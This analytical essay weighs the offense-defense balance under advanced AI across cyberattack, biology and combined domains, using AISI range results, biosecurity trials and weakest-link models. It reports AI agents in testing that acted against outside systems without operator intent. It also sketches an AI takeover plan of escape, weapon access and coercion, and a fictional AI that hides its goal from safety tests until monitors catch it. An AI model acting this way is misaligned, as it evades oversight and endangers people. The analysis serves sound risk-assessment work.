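| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
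| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

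AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that figure to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The length grows nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours, so this test can no longer measure the best models well.

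In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level, according to the security news site OODA Loop. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI reported that experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

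A less alarming outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The model succeeded in every test of attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but in only 52 percent of the tests of avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. If that gap persists, monitoring networks will become a more important part of defending them.

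Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones and took five months to build. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

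These results are very strong, but the test left out much of what protects a real company. No people or AI systems responded to the attack, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI considers its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets or better tools might improve the models' performance.

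Evidence also comes from outside test networks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at several laboratories and at AISI entered or acted against outside systems, which their operators had not intended. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response. In November the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may reflect greater attention to AI.

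Most attackers still don't need anything as capable as Astra. The NCSC's annual report, covered in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, records 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. Among large organizations, 88 percent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. AI makes it easier to look for these weaknesses, but it could also help defenders remove them.

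### Repair, proof and early access

At $168 a run, a company could pay $16,800 to have GPT-6.2 Astra attack a copy of its network 100 times, then fix the weaknesses the model found. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise, in which AISI used AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own research platform.

AI can both find and repair software flaws, though the evidence for repair is weaker so far. In the 2025 final of a competition run by the US research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, but the gap between finding and repairing matters because knowing about a flaw does not make a defender safer until the flaw is fixed.

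Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification says, could do more for defense than repairing flaws. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof took about 200,000 lines for a program of about 8,700. Few programs have a proof because writing one takes so much work, but AI might reduce that work greatly. A proof written by AI would also be easier to trust than most AI-written work, because a fairly simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it.

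Lohn points out that even a superintelligent attacker could not break provably secure software directly. It would have to attack one of the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works properly. A specification can also omit something important, and an employee can still give away a password. AI might eventually make most important software provably secure, but there is little evidence that this is happening yet.

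Defenders would also benefit from getting new AI models first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software, according to the research group Epoch AI. Suppose that, during such a head start, defenders find 99 percent of the flaws in the earlier example while attackers, with older tools, find 10 percent. The attackers' chance of having a usable flaw would then fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent.

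Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI model finds 90 of them each time it is run. If defenders use the model first, how long their advantage lasts depends on whether attackers later find the same flaws with it. If every run finds the same 90, defenders can repair them all and attackers will find nothing new, so early access has a lasting effect. If each run finds a different random 90, attackers will find about nine of the ten flaws left after the repairs, so early access only delays the attack. Real models probably fall somewhere in between.

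Defenders' head start may be short. British officials think that models with comparable cyber abilities may be available for anyone to download in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. A large software company might be able to prepare by then, but a water utility with equipment from the 1990s might not.

Whether early access to new models helps several powers coexist depends partly on what its recipients do with the software flaws they find. If an American company lets only the United States and its allies use a new model, they can defend themselves better, but they also learn of flaws in software that other countries use. Repairing those flaws publicly would protect rivals too, while keeping them secret would leave rivals and everyone else who runs the software exposed.

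### Cost and skill

A single cheap attack, such as the one that cost $168, can give a misleading picture of the offense-defense balance. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, the political scientist Rebecca Slayton (2017) argues that the balance depends on particular goals and on how skilled each organization is at managing complicated technology. Attackers have often succeeded because defenders manage their systems poorly and because breaking in is a simpler goal than keeping everyone out. Causing precise physical damage is much more expensive. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, very likely cost its makers more than it cost Iran to defend itself.

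The cost ratio alone favored the defense in that contest, but the attack went ahead. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the outcome at roughly a hundred times what they spent, so cost probably had little influence on their decisions. A shift in the cost ratio from 3:1 to 1:1 would matter little to a government that thinks a successful attack is worth a hundred times its cost.

If AI lets people rent expert skill by the hour, a small group can attack without years of experience, and a badly managed company can get expert defense. But the company must also replace old equipment, persuade its staff to cooperate and let the AI system make changes. By Slayton's argument, attackers will therefore probably benefit sooner, at least where poor management is the main obstacle to defense. Defenders could still gain more in the end, according to CSET, the Georgetown research center where Lohn works,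 if AI reliably does the routine work that overwhelms them and they keep pace with the discovery of new flaws.

### Harming a power and subduing it

Even a great advantage in cyberattack might not let one power rule another. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the internet is a poor substitute for armed force. Most cyber damage is temporary, so unless the attacker follows it with more lasting damage, the victim recovers and may retaliate. Cyber threats are also hard to make believable, because the attacker may have to reveal the flaw it plans to use, which the victim can then repair. Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks are most useful to states that already have strong armies.

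Suppose a cyberattack disables a country's air defenses and communications for three days. An invader that could seize the capital in two days might conquer the country, but one that needed three weeks would face restored defenses. The attacker would still need an army, but AI could make conquest easier by speeding up the invasion or by prolonging the outage, which it could do if it broke into systems as fast as the victim repaired them.

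In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, Lucas Kello (2013) objects that skeptics focus too much on whether cyberattacks amount to war. An attack can do serious economic and social harm without conquering anyone, and small groups can carry one out. He is right about the harm, but this does not refute Gartzke's point about conquest. A country whose banks and hospitals fail every few months is worse off but still has its government, army and territory.

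Gartzke's argument is less reassuring for a country whose army consists mostly of machines. If an attacker could take control of a rival's drones instead of merely shutting them off, it could add them to its own force. Separate control systems and weapons that don't share software would limit this danger but cost more.

AI companies and AI systems are especially vulnerable to cyberattack because their power lies largely in software. In Millidge's example, a leading AI system deletes every copy of its rival, which would be conquest by cyberattack alone. But a company can store copies of its model on disks disconnected from any network, where an intruder can't delete them remotely. An attack would then delay the company rather than destroy it, although a month's delay might be decisive in a very fast race. Theft of the leader's model, by contrast, could increase the number of strong powers.

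Secretly altering a rival's AI system so that it served the attacker would be more dangerous than deleting it. The rival would keep running the system and might use it to write software and train later models. Backups would help only if someone noticed the change and still had a copy from before it.

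## Biological weapons and defenses

A contagious pathogen, like a computer worm, keeps spreading without further effort by the attacker. But vaccinating a billion people takes far longer than patching a billion computers, which a software company can do overnight. This is one of the main reasons many specialists consider biology offense-dominant.

### Why attack looks easier

An outbreak that begins with 100 infections and doubles every three days reaches about 100,000 infections after a month and about 100 million after two, unless people change their behavior or become immune. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteers received a vaccine in March, but no Western government authorized one until December.

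A 2025 RAND report describes five asymmetries between biological attack and defense, which Stephen Turner summarizes in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Four favor the attacker:

- Pathogens spread faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine.
- Making a pathogen costs far less than protecting a population from it.
- Attackers choose the pathogen, the time and the place, while defenders must prepare for all of them.
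- Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, but a single failure by defenders could be a catastrophe.

The fifth factor favors defenders, who have more money and better laboratories than attackers and do not need to hide. RAND expects this advantage to shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

Turner's summary suggests that making a pathogen costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines and stockpiles cost billions. If an attack cost $500,000 and the defense $5 billion, the offense-defense balance would be 1:10,000. This ratio overstates the attacker's advantage because the same defenses work against many attackers and natural epidemics, and because the attacker's figure leaves out failed attempts.

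Defenders don't have to protect everyone perfectly, either. An outbreak shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each would normally infect three, masks prevent half of those infections, and cleaner air prevents 40 percent of the rest:

3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

The outbreak dies out, although neither measure is very effective alone. But if each infected person would normally infect six others, the two measures together would reduce that number only to 1.8, and the outbreak would grow.

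*The Defender's Advantage*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that defenders have the advantage. An attacker must succeed in secret and then move faster than defenders can detect the attack and manufacture a response, while defenders can build general tools, such as mRNA vaccines, and adapt them to a new disease within days. The essay acknowledges that these vaccines proved limited against a fast-mutating respiratory virus. Its argument is reasonable for the few countries that already have the tools and factories.

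### Destruction, conquest and blowback

A biological attack could reduce the number of powers without leaving the attacker in charge, because a pathogen can destroy a society but can't be used to occupy its capital or collect taxes.

Disease can still help an army that brings it. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) compares the worst possible biological attacks to the Black Death and to the epidemics that devastated Mesoamerica after Europeans arrived. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the Spanish conquest, while many of the invaders were immune because they had survived it as children. The Spaniards mostly didn't spread it on purpose, but it helped them conquer the Aztecs because it harmed the Aztecs much more than it harmed them.

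Without such a difference, a contagious weapon is dangerous to whoever uses it, because the disease may spread back to the attacker's own country (blowback). A more contagious weapon can do more harm but is also harder to keep out of that country. Anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person, carries little risk of blowback, but it also can't start a pandemic.

Defenses can remove this restraint if only one side has them. Suppose a government values an attack on its rival at 30, but blowback would do 100 worth of damage at home. It has good reason not to attack. If it then builds defenses that prevent 80 percent of that damage, only 20 remains, and the attack becomes worthwhile. If the rival builds equally good defenses, the attack does only a fifth as much harm to the rival. If the attack's value falls in proportion, to 6, the government again has reason to hold back.

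Vaccines and respirators are therefore safest when rivals have them too. A government that secretly stockpiled a vaccine against a rare disease might only fear an attack, but its neighbors could easily think it was preparing one. This is another example of the security dilemma. Sharing the vaccine would be one way to reassure the neighbors.

The Course Correct gives an example in which the victim's defenses protect the attacker. Stateground secretly has contagious weapons but has never used them on Countryland, for fear of infecting its own people. Countryland then builds huge walls along its borders to stop armies. The walls would also keep an outbreak inside Countryland, so Stateground has less to fear from starting one. The example works only if the walls stop most travel, and a modern country that trades with the world would struggle to contain a respiratory disease for long.

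Fear of blowback has never been a complete safeguard. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program for decades, even after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. According to *The four pillars*, a proposal for defenses against unknown pathogens, Soviet scientists tried to engineer diseases that would resist existing drugs.

### How much AI helps an attacker

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory comes from a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks resembled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the work. All could use the internet,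 and 77 could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells: 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

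The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

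The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which makes it easier than a real attempt. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the biosecurity group SecureBio report on a reanalysis, done with RAND, of the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, and 2026 models are more accurate. This suggests that a new trial might find a larger effect, although novices who get better advice may still not do better in the laboratory.

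Specialists often say that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that this lack is a weak safeguard because the simplest kinds of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports that argument. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. But the other 144 did not complete them, even though somebody else had bought the equipment.

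Developers have become more worried about their own models. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory test and found no evidence that its model helped, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). In a later test, people had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer serious mistakes than those who had only the internet. Anthropic then added stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. A written plan is much easier to produce than a weapon, and Anthropic describes the danger as unlikely but very serious.

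In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several attempts to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to the Greek outlet Enikos, which was reporting on a *New York Times* analysis. The trial provides little evidence about such users, who already have trained staff. Drew Endy, a biologist at Stanford, told the *Times* that today's chatbots have a "relatively limited" effect on the overall danger. Many of the experts the newspaper interviewed were more concerned about models trained directly on genetic data.

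Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that infected and killed bacteria. These viruses can't infect people, and designing one that could would be a different problem. But the result shows that AI can already do more in biology than explain textbook material, at least for experts with a good laboratory.

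### Defenses that could change the balance

Some defenses work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading. These matter most if attackers can design new ones.

| Defense | Works against an unknown pathogen? | When it helps | Cost and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early detection by genetic sequencing | Yes | Before hospitals notice an outbreak | One US design covers ten airports and 10,000 volunteers |
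| Reusable respirators | Yes, if it spreads through the air | At once, if people already have them | About $800 million for 16 million US workers |
| Cleaner indoor air | Yes, if it spreads through the air | At once, if the equipment is in place | About $1 billion for the same workers |
| Screening of DNA orders | Only in part | Before an attack | Customers of the companies that screen |
| Vaccines | Usually not | Months after an outbreak begins | Eventually most people, for billions of dollars |

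The estimates for respirators and air cleaning come from Patel and colleagues, who ask how the United States could keep its most important workers safe from a lethal, fast-spreading disease until a vaccine was ready. In the most dangerous workplaces, they estimate that the following product must reach 100,000:

protection from the worker's respirator × protection from the infected person's respirator × air changes per hour

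A good reusable respirator reduces the amount of pathogen its wearer inhales by a factor of about 200. If it also filters exhaled air, it should reduce the amount an infected wearer exhales by the same factor. When everyone wears one, the combined reduction is about 40,000-fold, and air cleaning equivalent to 2.5 air changes an hour is enough. If infected people wore no respirators, the room would need 500 air changes an hour, which is far too many to be practical. Workers' safety therefore depends on other people's respirators as well as their own.

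The researchers budget $50 for each respirator, about twice the normal price, to cover the expense of a rush order. At that price, one for every American would cost about $17 billion. The United States has relied mostly on disposable masks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* reports that the national stockpile held about 540 million of them in 2022, enough to last the country's 50 million essential workers about ten days at one mask a day. A reusable respirator can last for thousands of shifts. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) estimates that stockpiling them for health workers costs roughly a seventh as much per year as stockpiling disposable masks for single use.

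These estimates are encouraging, but they assume that workers never take off their respirators indoors and that the government acts quickly, which few governments did in 2020. Respirators and air filters would also not be enough against a pathogen that could multiply and persist in the environment. Patel and colleagues consider sealed shelters and full protective suits against such a pathogen, but recommend only building and testing prototypes for now.

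Early detection makes the other defenses more useful. If an outbreak doubles every three days, there are 128 times fewer cases when it is discovered three weeks sooner. Most medical tests detect only one disease, so they can miss a new one. Patel and colleagues propose sequencing all the genetic material in daily samples of airport wastewater and nasal swabs, which could reveal a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone feels ill. But a warning achieves little if there are no respirators to hand out.

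Screening is meant to prevent an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. In June 2026, scientists and AI executives asked for stricter controls in an open letter. The United States has since introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a headline summary in Homeland Security Newswire. Screening is cheap compared with a pandemic, but it works best against known pathogens, and a state can avoid it by making its own DNA.

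Another option is to restrict the data that biological AI models learn from. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a proposal for tiered access, in which only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. Restricting data could also slow research on new medicines, including the ones defenders need.

Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab for medical research and preventing misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, the Hindustan Times reports. AI could speed up vaccine design, but designing the COVID-19 vaccines took only a small part of 2020. Most of the delay came from trials and manufacturing, which will probably be harder to speed up with AI.

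### States, small groups and AI systems

Blocking access to information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state has its own laboratories and suppliers, so other states mostly have to deter it. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defense against both kinds of attacker.

A state that uses a contagious weapon risks provoking retaliation and infecting its own population. But an epidemic can look natural, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about how COVID-19 began. A state that thought nobody could trace an attack would fear retaliation less, though it would still have to worry about infecting its own people.

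A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about either. So far, such groups have had little success with biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in the 1990s and killed nobody, despite having money and trained scientists, and the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five people. This record is partly due to the difficulty of the work, which AI could reduce.

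An autonomous AI system could not catch a disease, but for now it would still have a practical reason not to cause a pandemic, because it needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centers. That reason would disappear if robots could do the work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own.

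## Does one undefended domain decide the whole?

A country could be safe from invasion and hacking and still have no defense against an engineered disease. Under the weakest-link rule, its overall security is only as good as its security in the worst-defended domain. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, by Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, calls a version of this rule the "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if offense can win in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover.

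The theorem is true almost by definition, because winning in a domain that is sufficient for takeover means taking over. It matters only if such a domain exists. Barten and Martin say it is unclear how strong an attacker would have to be in a single domain to take over, though they think the ability to make an extremely deadly pathogen might be enough. Their list of possible domains also includes "creating new science/technology", which is so broad that an attacker who won there might win everywhere.

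They imagine an AI system that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. This plan needs several different abilities and fails if any step fails, so an attacker can have weak links too. If each of the four steps had a 50 percent chance of success, the plan would work about 6 percent of the time. But an attacker that could try twenty such plans, with independent results, would have a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

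### Where the rule comes from

Hirshleifer, the economist who modeled anarchy, introduced the weakest-link rule in 1983 in a paper on public goods, which are benefits that a whole community shares. His example was a round island whose residents each build part of the dike around it. The sea comes in over the lowest part, so raising the rest does no good. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the rule as

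X = min xᵢ

where xᵢ is each person's contribution and X is the protection that everyone gets. If three residents build dikes 3, 3 and 1 meters high, a flood of more than one meter gets in. Under the opposite rule, which he called best-shot, only the largest contribution counts. Sandler (2006) describes how these rules apply to alliances, counterterrorism and efforts to stop the spread of weapons.

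The sea presses on every part of a dike at once, but a human attacker has to find the weakest point and be able to attack it. Whether the weakest-link rule applies also depends on what the attacker wants. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, quote the IRA's statement after it bombed the hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying and failed to kill her: "We only have to be lucky once." That was true if the goal was to kill a prime minister, but not if it was to govern Britain, which would have survived her death. Arce and colleagues add that governments may face a weakest-link problem partly because voters judge them by whether they prevent every attack.

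### Strong everywhere, but still too expensive

A defender can have the advantage in every domain and still be at a disadvantage overall, because it has to pay for all its defenses while an attacker pays for only one attack. Suppose the offense-defense balance is 2:1 in each of three domains, meaning that an attacker must spend twice as much as the defender to break through. If the defender spends $10 million on each domain, it spends $30 million in total, but an attacker needs only $20 million to break through in one. The overall balance is therefore 2:3, and the conflict as a whole is offense-dominant.

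If the balances in the separate domains are b₁, b₂ and so on, and the defender divides its money as well as possible, the overall balance is

1 / (1/b₁ + 1/b₂ + … + 1/bₙ)

With balances of 3:1, 2:1 and 1:2, this comes to about 1:2.8, which is worse than the weakest domain alone. The formula assumes that money spent in one domain does nothing for the others. That is sometimes too pessimistic, since a country that protects its power stations from hackers also helps its hospitals cope with an epidemic.

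Game theorists have found a similar disadvantage when each side has to guess what the other will do. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes a model in which whoever commits more resources to a point wins it, and the attacker needs to win only one point. The defender does best to protect every point equally, by an amount the attacker can't predict, and the attacker does best to put all its resources into one point chosen at random. Defending n points is then as hard as defending one point against an attacker with n times the resources. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources keeps the attacker out 95 percent of the time if it has one point to protect, 85 percent if three, and 50 percent if ten.

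Clark and Konrad (2007) find in *Asymmetric Conflict* that if there are enough fronts, the defender gets nothing from the contest even when it has an advantage on each one, and that it sometimes surrenders without a fight. The number of domains may therefore matter as much as the balance within each. AI could make powers less safe by opening up several new ways to attack, even if the defender had the advantage against each of them.

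### Minimum, product and average

The chances that defenses hold in different domains can also be combined in several ways. For example, a country's defenses might have a 0.99 chance of holding for a year in each of two domains and a 0.90 chance in a third.

| Rule | Chance that the country gets through the year | What the rule assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | It finds the weakest domain and attacks only there. |
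| Product | 0.88 | It attacks in all three domains, and the results are independent. |
| Average | 0.96 | It attacks in one domain, which it picks at random. |

The minimum assumes the attacker can switch freely between domains. It is also right if failures coincide, so that anything bad enough to break a strong domain always breaks the weak one too. The product assumes the attacker, or several attackers with different skills, will try every domain, so no switching is needed. The average fits an attacker that can't tell which domain is weakest.

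Most of the improvement available under the product rule is in the weak domain.

| Change | Chance of surviving one year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 29% |
| Make both strong domains perfect | 90% | 35% |
| Raise the weak domain to 0.99 | 97% | 74% |

Strong domains still matter under the product rule. One more percentage point of safety in the weak domain adds 0.98 points to the total, compared with 0.89 for a strong domain. The weak domain matters most because it has ten points left to gain, while the strong ones have one each. If a small improvement to a strong domain cost much less, it would be the better purchase, though under the minimum rule it would add nothing to the total.

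The Course Correct tries out an average of a different kind, across conflicts between countries. Countryland's compound balance is 3:1 with one neighbor and 1:50 with Stateground, which has biological weapons. The essay takes the geometric mean:

√(3 × 1/50) ≈ 1/4

The essay concludes that the system as a whole favors offense but leaves open whether averaging is the right method. It probably isn't if any one of the conflicts could be fatal. If Countryland improved its balance with the first neighbor from 3:1 to 50:1, the mean would rise to 1:1, but Stateground's germs would be as dangerous as before. The essay also suggests weighting conflicts by how much harm they would do. Alternatively, it suggests asking whether any conflict is so offense-dominant that a rogue AI could exploit it, which is close to the weakest-link rule.

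How easily attackers can switch between domains depends on who they are. *Managing asymmetric conflict* (Smith, García-Alonso and colleagues, 2006) models an established power that first decides how much effort to make, and challengers that then choose how different from it to be. A state that has spent decades building a navy can't quickly become a leader in biological weapons, and a cult with two biologists can't build warships. AI could make switching much easier, because the same general-purpose system might help with software, laboratory work and drone design. If so, the minimum will describe attackers better than it does now.

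### When there are many attackers

The weakest domain for one attacker may not be the weakest against all of them together. If each of n attackers has a chance p of succeeding in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance each year of losing a land war to any given enemy and a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic biological attack by any given group. If two neighbors have large enough armies and fifty groups could make a pathogen, the yearly risk is 19 percent on land and 39 percent from disease, so biology is the weaker domain despite the lower risk from each attacker. To get the biological risk down to 1 percent, the country would have to cut each group's chance to about one in 5,000.

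The attackers may not be independent, though. If all fifty groups relied on the same AI model, a good safeguard in that model could stop most of them at once, and its failure could help them all. Defenders may also learn from a failed attack how to stop the next one.

### Whether strength elsewhere can make up for a gap

A country that can't stop an attack in one domain may be able to retaliate in another. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President Bush warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had both and used neither against the coalition, although fear of retaliation may not have been the only reason. The threat can work even if attacks are hard to trace. If a government would lose ten times as much from retaliation as it would gain from a secret biological attack, it should hold back if it has more than a one in ten chance of being caught.

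Deterrence is a fairly good answer to the single domain theorem for states, but not for groups with nothing to lose. It also makes some domains more important than they look. For example, a cyberattack that cut off a nuclear power's command network would expose the country to every attack that fear of retaliation had deterred.

Layered defenses are another possible answer. They work well within one domain, as in the earlier example of an attacker that needs a flaw in each of three computer systems. Defenses in separate domains don't combine this way, because an attacker can go around the strong ones. If each of three domains is 90 percent safe and all three are attacked, the chance that at least one fails is 27 percent.

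Barten and Martin illustrate layered defense with a story about an AI system, LogiCore-7, that passes its safety tests while hiding its real goal. Monitoring systems later detect its unusual network traffic and use of computing power, and people shut it down. The story shows how layers ought to work, but it is fiction, and a more capable system might also hide its traffic.

They also point out that defensive AI, unlike a rogue system, has to obey the law. An AI security company may have no right to act outside its clients' computers, and an AI police force may be unable to act before a crime is committed or outside its own country. A rogue system could therefore operate from wherever the police are weakest, in which case the weak link is a country rather than a domain. But lawful defenders can get money, staff and help from the authorities much more openly.

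Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin doubts that one offense-dominant domain is enough to cause disaster. In an interview, he pointed out that cannon defeated castles, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attack more than it did a thousand years ago. The comparison works for conquest, where cannon, infantry and ships all contribute to the same result, but less well for disease, since an army can't stop a virus.

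Buterin (2025) argues more convincingly, in *My response to AI 2027*, that defenders will have advanced technology too. He is replying to a scenario in which a misaligned AI system kills most or all of humanity. He expects that if medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029, people could by 2030 wear devices that make and inject protection against new infections. But he admits that his arguments about biology don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life). The undefended domain could also be one that nobody has thought of.

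### Conquest and destruction

An attacker that is very likely to do terrible damage to a rival may still be very unlikely to conquer it. For example, an attacker might have an 80 percent chance of success in a biological attack, 50 percent in a cyberattack and 10 percent in a land invasion, all independent. It would have a 91 percent chance of destroying its rival if any one success were enough, but only a 4 percent chance of conquering and holding the country if that required all three.

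One attack might make another more likely to succeed. If disease and computer failures raised the invasion's chance of success from 10 to 40 percent, the chance of conquest would quadruple to 16 percent, still far below the chance of destruction. For conquest, the weakest-link rule applies mostly to the attacker, because the attacker needs some success in everything that conquest requires.

The main way around this is coercion. An attacker that can destroy a country might make it surrender without occupying it, as in Barten and Martin's example of an AI system with one terrible weapon. The early nuclear age gives some reason to doubt that this would work. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. But the American arsenal was small then, and the US government wasn't trying to rule the world. An AI system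 with a larger arsenal and no fear of public opinion might make threats more aggressively.

Destruction also comes in degrees. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, but most of its kingdoms survived, and England and France were fighting each other again within a decade. Arce and colleagues contrast their own model, in which one breach means defeat, with models in which a damaged system keeps working, but less well. A modern country could fit either kind of model. If too many power station and water workers fell ill, failures in one service could spread to others, so RAND recommends protecting workers who keep essential services running. A country that did so might survive even with a serious weakness in biological defense.

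Killing everyone would be harder still. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND researchers consider human extinction caused by AI possible but extremely difficult, and see pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, makes the case for a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* This is reassuring about extinction, but a power can cease to exist while many of its citizens are still alive.

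### Which domains could be enough

| Domain | Enough to conquer? | Enough to destroy? |
|---|---|---|
| Land warfare, including drones | Yes, for a strong state whose victim has no nuclear weapons or powerful ally | Yes, for the same state |
| Cyberattack | Perhaps, against an AI company or AI system, but probably not against a country | Perhaps, against an AI company or AI system without good backups |
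| Biology | No, except as help for an invader whose own people are protected | Possibly, for a state, a skilled small group or an AI system that no longer needs people |
| Nuclear weapons with a reliable shield | Perhaps, for a state that could disarm its rivals and then threaten them | Yes |
| Persuasion | Perhaps, for an AI system that leaders already trust | Not directly |

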